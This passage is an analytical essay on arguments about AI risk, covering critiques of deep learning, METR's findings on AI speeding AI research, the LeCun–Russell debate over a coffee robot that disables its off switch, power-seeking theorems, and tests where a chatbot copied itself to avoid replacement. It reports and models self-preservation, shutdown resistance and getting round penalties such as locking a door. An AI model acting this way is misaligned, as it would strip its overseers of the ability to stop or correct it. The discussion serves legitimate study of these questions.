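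Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran a test of this kind with a later method on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When they moved the paddle up a few pixels, the trained agent averaged 0.6 points and their own system averaged 41. This is limited evidence because the researchers were promoting a rival approach and had trained the failing agent on only 200,000 frames. They also gave no score for it on the normal version, so readers can't tell how much the change hurt its performance.

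Gamrian and Goldberg ran a stronger test in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018). Their agent trained on 43 million frames and scored 302 on the normal game. They then added decorations that had no effect on play, and trained a separate network to convert each altered screen back into an ordinary one before the agent received it.

| Change to the screen | Agent's score | Score with the screen converted back |
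|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | – |
| A fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves occasionally | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

Training the agent further took as long as training a new one from scratch, and sometimes longer. But the last column shows that the agent had not lost its ability to play. It failed because its way of processing the screen was fragile, which another neural network could fix.

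Lake and colleagues were more interested in how much practice such systems needed. In Frostbite, an Atari game about building an igloo from moving ice floes, DeepMind's network played the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers matched the professional after watching two minutes of video and playing for at most twenty minutes. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the professional's score, but still needed hundreds of hours. An early reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person brings years of experience to a new game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this difference was exactly their point.

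Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, collected ten criticisms of deep learning in early 2018. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, concluded that researchers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. His list, as reproduced in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), includes a need for large amounts of data, a limited ability to transfer learning to new tasks, trouble with open-ended inference, and an inability to tell causes from correlations. Marcus qualified each of these with "thus far".

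### Bengio's list, ten years later

In January 2016 MIT Technology Review asked Yoshua Bengio, who later changed his mind about the risk, whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing. Bengio (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. He called the machines of the day "dumb" and named several specific things they could not do, which can be checked against later systems.

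One complaint was that deep learning depended on labelled data. Bengio objected that people had to mark the pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of images, which is not how humans or animals learn, and concluded that the field was "missing something big". Language models removed most of this obstacle. They train by predicting the next word in ordinary text, so nobody has to label the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned this way from hundreds of billions of words. It could then translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after being given a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. As with machine translation, the model could do these tasks without learning the way people do. This also weakened the complaint about transfer, because one network now did tasks that had each needed a separate one. Human judgements still had a smaller role, as ratings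 used to steer a model after it had learned from text.

He also listed reasoning, and expected that researchers would have to "marry" deep learning with older work on logic. Mostly, they did not build in a separate logical component. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and further training rewards steps that lead to correct results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, lists AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among recent advances. It also mentions a formal version, in the proof language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of one of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. Something like the combination Bengio expected did occur in this work, because a conventional logic program called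 a proof checker verified each step.

Long practical tasks also require reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Success half the time is a low standard, but METR's explainer, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the trend at 80 per cent reliability closely resembles the one at 50. It gives no figures for 99 per cent because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also warns that agents do much worse when judges assess their work as a whole than when an automatic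 test scores it.

The most consequential objection concerned self-improvement. Bengio said that a machine did improve itself, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", and that the algorithms of the day were nothing like programs that rewrite themselves. This is still mostly true of a single network, which does not redesign itself while it runs. But I. J. Good's argument requires only that machines help to design better machines, and there is now evidence that they do.

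Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. These figures are rough. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

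"Very, very slowly" no longer describes the situation, but people who study the subject disagree about what follows. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), agreed that AI would take over AI research sooner than expected, but thought that an intelligence explosion after that was "far from inevitable". Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, though it evidently has not yet.

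### How much unreliability remains

Bengio's remaining item was understanding language. He said a machine would understand a paragraph when people could ask it any question about the text and get the kind of reasonable answer a human would give. Chatbots now routinely answer questions about whole documents this way. But his test covers any question, and a system can answer nearly every question well and still fail on an easy one.

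To measure such failures, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy to explain and need no expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times. They then calculated how often a model's single answer is right, and how often it would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

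The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required sixteen correct answers in a row to the same question, those five averaged 85.8 per cent and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent. The best model scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure. If its mistakes had been random, it would have scored only about 70 per cent on the stricter measure. Its mistakes instead cluster on particular questions, so repeating a question often produces the same mistake.

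Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. That is below the best models, though nobody measured whether the volunteers could answer correctly sixteen times in a row. The comparison also favours people, because the team kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and only groups whose original question at least three of four volunteers had solved. A clearer finding is that people and models struggled with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models often failed at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

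Problems of visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the largest group involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. Brooks had made a similar complaint about the baby photograph, that the network could not locate the baby. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered as if a false premise were true or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing a changed detail that altered the answer. These errors are somewhat like those Jia and Liang found. In 2015 such failures were close to a full description of what networks could not do. They now occur in a small minority of cases, in systems that also do research mathematics.

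### From narrow systems to a safe future

The sceptics described the systems of 2015 accurately. Their inferences about the future are less secure, as Rutherford's were about atomic power. Brooks estimated "most likely, centuries", but in the same essay he called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". He cited a review of 95 predictions made since 1950, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else at forecasting human-level AI. He did not apply this finding to his own forecast. In the 2015 essay, he also recalled that many researchers had been sure backpropagation had no future. It turned into deep learning, and he admitted they had been wrong.

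In 2015 it was reasonable to conclude from the failures in Breakout and the 924 hours of Frostbite that human-level AI would not arrive within a few years, and that forecast was correct. Nothing in the experiments showed that it would take centuries or never arrive, and the people who ran them mostly did not claim otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as a flaw to fix. Lake and colleagues expected future networks to look very different and perhaps to acquire the missing abilities. They also wrote that their article had little bearing on AI research that does not try to imitate people. A superintelligence could outperform people without learning a game as quickly as they do.

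In 2016, a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* made a similar complaint, writing that Bengio's interview dealt thoroughly with the idea that disaster was imminent but skipped the possibility of extinction later on. This is slightly unfair to Bengio. He answered "Absolutely" when asked whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences, though he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

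Brittleness is also somewhat reassuring whatever the timing, because a system that makes silly mistakes ought to be bad at overthrowing anyone. If a plan has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole plan has only a 37 per cent chance of success, and a secret plan may not allow a second attempt. An unreliable system would also probably fail visibly before it became capable enough to succeed, which would give people some warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, even though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

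The protection is limited, however. A system that catches and corrects its own mistakes can still finish a long task, and the rapid gains in METR's tests suggest that models are getting better at this. An unreliable system can also do great damage without planning to. If people put it in charge of something important because it is usually right, a single confident mistake may cause that damage, and an attacker may find an input that triggers one.

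Brittleness could also affect what a system is trying to do. An image network applied the label "ostrich" correctly to ordinary photographs but wrongly to slightly altered ones. A more capable system could likewise misjudge what counts as harm, or what its users want, while still planning well, much as the Breakout agent could still play once another network had repaired its view of the screen. Bostrom's machine that paralyses people's faces into smiles fails in roughly this way. Companies have strong reasons to fix failures of skill because customers notice them and complain. If a system's goal matched its designers' wishes in every test and departed from them only in unfamiliar conditions, nobody would have a reason to complain until those conditions arose.

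## The argument that machines have no drives

Some sceptics thought that even a very capable machine would have no wish to harm anyone. They accepted that it might cause accidents, but thought it would not try to take over, because only a creature with a will of its own would do that.

### Intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni made this case in December 2014, in an essay answering Musk and Hawking. *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". People assumed that a smart computer would create its own goals and have its own will, which Etzioni compared to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He gave the example of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had no desire to enter *Wheel of Fortune*. He granted that computer viruses act by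 themselves and that some are scary, but said they are not intelligent.

Three years later Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions". A group of teenagers drinking on a Saturday night has plenty of autonomy and little intelligence. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is highly intelligent in one narrow way, but it cannot decide to play another game.

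Other researchers said that machines lacked consciousness. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a blog post from May 2015, quotes Ng saying that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience. It also quotes Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Both may well have been right, but Muehlhauser had already explained that the worry was not about machines becoming conscious.

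Etzioni's argument is harder to answer, partly because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it. Etzioni and Bostrom disagree about how much autonomy a dangerous machine would need. "Autonomy" can mean choosing one's own final goals, or it can mean pursuing a given goal without a person approving each step. A computer virus has only the second kind, because a programmer decided what it would do, but Etzioni still counted it as dangerous. Bostrom's argument requires only the second kind, combined with high intelligence. Each of Etzioni's examples had only one of these two properties, but an engineer could build a system with both.

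One of Etzioni's own examples shows how a machine without a will could do harm. He imagined telling his laptop's assistant to reduce his hard drive use. It obeys by deleting a dataset that took years to assemble and has no backup, then a funding proposal and all its copies. Etzioni attributed this to machines' lack of common sense about what counts as harm, and he wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system. But a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere with its off switch, and researchers argued about this publicly two years later.

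### Evolution and the survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador tried to explain why people expect intelligent machines to be power-hungry. They argued that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce, so people associate it with the urge to dominate. But intelligence is only a means to an end, they wrote, and does not produce that urge any more "than horns do". Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured animals that had them. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

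LeCun and Zador used examples of intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males of both species do fight, but over mates.

The strongest form of this view is that a machine could be much more intelligent than any person and still be safe unless somebody gave it a dangerous goal. The argument therefore does not depend on AI being weak or far away. In a Facebook discussion of the essay, LeCun wrote, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

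The animals are good evidence that intelligence alone does not make a creature seek dominance, but they don't show that only an instinct can, because evolution might be just one of several ways to produce a system that protects itself. Bostrom's fear was also not about social dominance. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* recalls what Russell named the "gorilla problem", which is that the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Humans did not need an urge to outrank gorillas to gain this power over them.

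The claim that AI escapes natural selection is also disputed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet the three standard conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, some will do better than others, and later systems will inherit features of the successful ones. He expected this to produce selfish machines. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that this process is closer to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people choose the traits they like, such as obedience. Engineers also make deliberate changes and copy ideas from rival systems, which makes the process even less like blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

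Boudry and Friederich defend LeCun and Zador's argument about evolution fairly well. But they explicitly leave aside instrumental convergence, which would give a machine a reason to protect itself even if nothing like evolution had shaped it.

### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds wrote that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly. Olds said an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal. Russell then gave his coffee robot example. He said it was trivial to construct a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions step by step to collect rewards, in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches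 off the human, the best plan includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred, emotions or survival instinct.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. He listed several such safeguards. He also argued that the robot's reason for protecting itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that subgoals of this kind are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he said, orangutans would try to dominate too.

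Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan. Unless the robot were omnipotent, he argued, people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If it were omnipotent, it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that attacking people was optimal in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was also something "we are trying to avoid". This is a fair reply, because although Zador had given reasons to doubt that the robot would kill anyone, people still couldn't control a robot that had put a force field around its off switch.

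Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee is not worth a human life. Russell replied that researchers were doing this "all the time," because the standard method in AI was to give a machine a fixed objective and assume it was the right one. Rossi agreed that aligning machines with human values was still a research problem, but she was more optimistic than Russell about solving it.

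Nobody in the exchange conceded the main point. By the time Bengio tried to summarise both sides, they were no longer really arguing about instincts. He thought the main disagreement was over whether people could handle imperfectly aligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining existential risk. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution but was not sure there would be one.

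### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it can disable the switch first without penalty, its expected reward is 1. An optimal agent maximizes expected reward, so it disables the switch. The reward has no term for survival, and the agent would do the same if the chance of shutdown were one in a million.

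Zador's objection adds the chance, *r*, that people retaliate when the robot disables its switch. If retaliation always stops the robot from delivering the coffee, disabling the switch has an expected value of 1 − *r*, which is more than 0.95 only if *r* is below 5 per cent. More generally, the robot gains from disabling the switch only if retaliation is less likely than shutdown would have been.

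| Chance of shutdown | Chance of retaliation | Reward if robot leaves switch alone | Reward if robot disables switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The third row supports Zador, because a weak robot that people can easily catch does better by leaving the switch alone. But *r* would probably fall as the robot became more capable, since it could then disable the switch without anyone noticing. The last row shows that if people distrust the robot and become more likely to switch it off, it has more to gain from stopping them, which can make stopping them worthwhile even at a higher risk of retaliation.

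LeCun was right about tasks with a clear end, because the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch once it has delivered the coffee. Olds's stock market system can always make more money, so its task has no such end. LeCun was also right that the incentive can be weak. In the first row, disabling the switch gains only 0.05, and any larger penalty for doing so would outweigh that gain. The robot disables the switch because its objective includes no such penalty.

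People usually weigh a goal against other things they care about. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that a person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point about money in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes that the argument for catastrophe has to show not only that power is useful to an agent, but also that the agent would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently and would accept that result in pursuit of its goals.

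### Optimal agents and trained ones

Russell's example proves its point only for an agent that always takes the best action for its stated reward and knows about the switch. It doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. LeCun made this point near the end of the exchange, in what may be his best reply. "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous," he wrote. He said engineers trained systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the systems then carried out the task without referring to the objective, so they had "no way to spontaneously deviate" from what they had learned. He acknowledged that some agents in games and simple simulations found new strategies, but said they learned far too slowly for the real world.

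This was an accurate description of an image classifier, which uses its error measure only during training, to adjust the weights. The same could be true of a coffee robot that learns by trial and error. If it never encounters the off switch in training, it has no opportunity to learn to disable the switch. But if it sometimes blocks the switch by accident and so delivers more coffee, training will reinforce the blocking. The trained robot might then block the switch out of something like habit, without reasoning about the consequences.

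LeCun went too far in concluding that a trained system cannot deviate. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. As LeCun said, the agent was no longer consulting the training objective, but it still behaved as if it had a goal, and the wrong one. Thorstad doubts that this shows much about advanced AI, since the agent was very simple and any current language model can explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But a system can know what people intended and still do something else.

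The other part of LeCun's reply has held up less well since 2019, when nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise its own strategies in the real world. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long plans on computers, often after being trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for completing tasks.

### The power-seeking theorems

The exchange was about one robot with one goal, but Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, wanted to prove something about goals in general. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) cites LeCun and Zador's essay as an example of the view that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating machines as if they were human. It then analyzes how an optimal agent would act under most of the goals it might have.

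They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from then on. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

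In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or go to one of nine rooms and stay there, and each of the ten outcomes has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the outcomes, shutting down has the highest reward in one tenth, so an optimal agent stays on in the other nine tenths. In their main results, Turner and colleagues proved similar claims for much more complicated environments. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore does better by staying alive under most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

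If LeCun and Zador meant that a machine could protect itself only if someone gave it that instinct, the theorems show that they were wrong. But Turner and colleagues also wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems apply to optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments, and real environments are rarely like that. They also give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, while engineers choose rewards on purpose. The researchers did not yet know when an agent seeking power in their sense would take power from others.

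Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the results to many agents that are not optimal. The result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) requires only that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent's choices from one outcome to another. This did not resolve the problem LeCun had raised. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward that engineers used in training.

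Turner then decided that they mostly do not. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", because he had written two papers that made them. He argued that reward in modern reinforcement learning is a tool for controlling how strongly each training step changes the network, and that nothing guarantees the trained network will seek it. He also thought that counting possibilities was a bad way to predict what training produces. Far more networks memorise their training examples than learn the general rule behind them, yet training often finds one that has learned the rule.

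This is quite close to LeCun's position, though Turner had spent thousands of hours on the opposing argument. His criticism was about systems like the chatbots of the time, which mostly learned from text, and he did not claim that AI is safe. When a commenter asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many different settings, he agreed that it could be "a very bad idea", because "you train for agency, you might well get agency". He still did not think it obvious that this would lead to disaster by default.

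Thorstad attacks the counting more directly. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep and which it can never leave. With 91 Dreamland states and the nine rooms of the simplified example, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 91 per cent of the shuffles. By the same reasoning that led to the prediction that most agents would avoid shutdown, most would now retire to Dreamland. If that is right, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

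I find no good way around this for the claim about most goals, but Russell's robot does not depend on it.

His robot has a known goal, so anyone can work out what it gains by disabling its switch without counting the other goals it might have had. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little unless one knows a good deal about the agent's goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This fits the coffee example, where disabling the switch helps the robot only if it can probably get away with it.

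### Whether today's models want to survive

Some people who warn about AI now make a much stronger claim than Russell did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos conference in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He said it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

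In April 2026 Quanta Magazine compared Hinton's story with the transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that "nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email that explained the planned shutdown and how it might copy itself. Quanta concluded that the chatbot had no concern for its own survival until people told it to care.

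Several groups have reported that models sometimes act to avoid shutdown or replacement in tests. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures this tendency. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the three research groups it discusses do not claim that the models have any stake in their own existence.

Quanta's account is a good reason to reject Hinton's remark that these systems "want to survive like we do". It does less to weaken the argument about subgoals, which Hinton turned to when Quanta questioned him. According to Quanta, the researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy above everything else, and copying itself was a means to that end. This is close to Russell's example of the coffee robot. But the experiment is weak evidence about what a system would do unprompted, because the researchers supplied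 both the single-minded goal and the method.

Quanta also consulted Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who studies autonomy in living things. He thinks an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, whose parts depended on one another and could fail if it acted badly. A chatbot's existence does not depend on what it writes. On this view, self-preservation has to be a system's most basic goal, not a subgoal, so Hinton's argument fails.

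Even if Di Paolo is right about what it takes to care, a program can avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man without caring about anything. Likewise, the coffee robot disables its switch because it can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off. Mitchell, who rejects Hinton's argument, told Quanta that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

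## The argument that engineers would build in safeguards

The coffee robot disables its off switch because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. LeCun's second argument in the 2019 exchange was that competent people would include a term that did. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes, which would also kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

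### Brakes, laws and police

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun listed further protections in case the first set of terms proved inadequate. Engineers would keep a way to add new terms when a machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way. The machine would also be open to physical attack however clever it was, since even a virus can kill a person. And people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun thought the second machine would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these specialised machines to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

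The claim about specialists is the weakest of these. A chess program beats a general-purpose system at chess partly because its designers knew which game it would play, but the designers of a policing machine would not know what a rogue system would try.

LeCun also argued that humanity had been correcting bad objectives for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws deter theft by punishing it. Societies even correct corporations and governments, which he called superhuman entities. Machines should be easier to correct, he argued, because engineers can change their objectives directly.

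He conceded that attempts to control corporations and governments sometimes fail, and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell took up the example of fossil-fuel companies, which he said had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and had campaigned successfully to go on burning carbon. If he is right, people can see what is wrong with an objective and still fail to change it, because whoever is pursuing it has the power to stop them.

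### The coffee robot with a penalty

A safeguard is easy to add to the coffee robot. As before, the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and has a 5 per cent chance of being switched off on the way. If it also loses 0.5 for disabling the switch, then disabling it yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while leaving it alone yields 0.95 on average, so the robot leaves it alone.

But the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. The engineers' penalty would not apply if they had not anticipated this.

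| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for that and for locking the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the switch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Locks the door | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third column shows that the first penalty fully prevents the harm the engineers foresaw but not the other one. A larger penalty would not help, because the robot never incurs it. In the last column, the engineers have noticed the locked door and added a second term, as LeCun expected them to. This repair also works, provided that the first failure did no lasting damage and the engineers can still reach the robot, which the locked door prevents in this case.

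Engineers could try a broader rule, penalizing anything that makes shutdown less likely. That covers doors, but it also penalizes the robot for walking quickly, since a faster trip leaves people less time to switch it off. Someone still has to decide which cases count. Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, said there were too many such caveats to write into an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough.

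Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his approach, a machine is uncertain what people value and avoids disturbing things whose value is unclear. Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent chance that people would mind the locked door, which would mean a loss of 1. Locking it is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, less than the 0.95 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves the door unlocked even though nobody mentioned doors. At 4 per cent, it would lock the door. The method therefore doesn't need a complete list of harms, but it does depend on the machine being uncertain enough about the right things.

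### Facebook's change of objective

LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, gave the company as an example of engineers correcting an objective. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, he said, and about two years earlier it had stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. The platform was not especially intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and capable engineers had still given it a bad objective.

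LeCun called the story "unremarkable". He argued that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change them and do so when bad effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell agreed on this, but thought they differed on the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify, and with enough power to threaten humanity.

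Russell is right on the narrower point, because Facebook, where LeCun worked, had made the very mistake LeCun had called unbelievably stupid. But Facebook did correct it, and its ranking software did nothing to prevent the correction. The example is good evidence only about software that cannot plan. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that a system that can plan would have a reason to keep its present objective. LeCun would presumably add a penalty for resisting updates. Engineers can certainly foresee the need for that penalty, but they would also have to foresee the ways a system could get around it.

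Bengio raised the possibility of systems clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, much as some image generators are trained against a second network that evaluates their output. Bengio pointed out that such evaluating networks tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed one fails because the generator ends up producing the same output repeatedly.

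Bengio suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of a solution might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, which makes the dispute one about how much danger is tolerable. LeCun never adopted that figure. But if the other 0.1 per cent meant extinction, the expected toll among eight billion people would be eight million deaths. LeCun expected mistakes "as with any new technology", and mentioned that early jetliners had lost their wings. Engineers learned from those crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. In his last comment in the exchange, Bengio said that mistakes become more harmful as systems gain power, which leaves less time and warning to react.

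### Objective-driven AI

LeCun had also complained that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Three years later he published his own design, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlined in February. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) gave the full proposal in June. He later called the approach objective-driven AI.

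The machine would choose each action by planning:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, a learned simulator, predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores the prediction. One part measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail terms add a cost for every dangerous state along the way.
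5. The actor adjusts the sequence until the total cost is as low as it can get, carries out the first action, and the cycle begins again.

LeCun suggested empathy and submission to humans as guardrails, along with many simple rules. One rule, according to The Decoder, was not to swing an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. Its quickest route to the sink has a task penalty of 1, but passes close enough to someone to add a guardrail penalty of 100. A detour has a task penalty of 3 and no guardrail penalty, so the robot takes the detour.

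LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, that guardrails could make systems "safe by construction". Their attraction is that they apply to every plan before the machine acts. A chatbot's good behaviour comes from training, which is not guaranteed to carry over to a new situation.

That holds only if the world model predicts harm and the cost module detects it. If the world model doesn't predict that someone will step into the robot's path, the quick route has a total cost of 1 and the robot takes it. The same slides list learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the "problems to solve".

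With this design, LeCun also loses his best reply to Russell, that trained systems carry out a task without referring to the objective. His new machine refers to its objective at every step and searches for the best way to satisfy it, which makes it much more like Russell's coffee robot. The guardrails would have to provide the safety that LeCun had previously attributed to a lack of autonomy.

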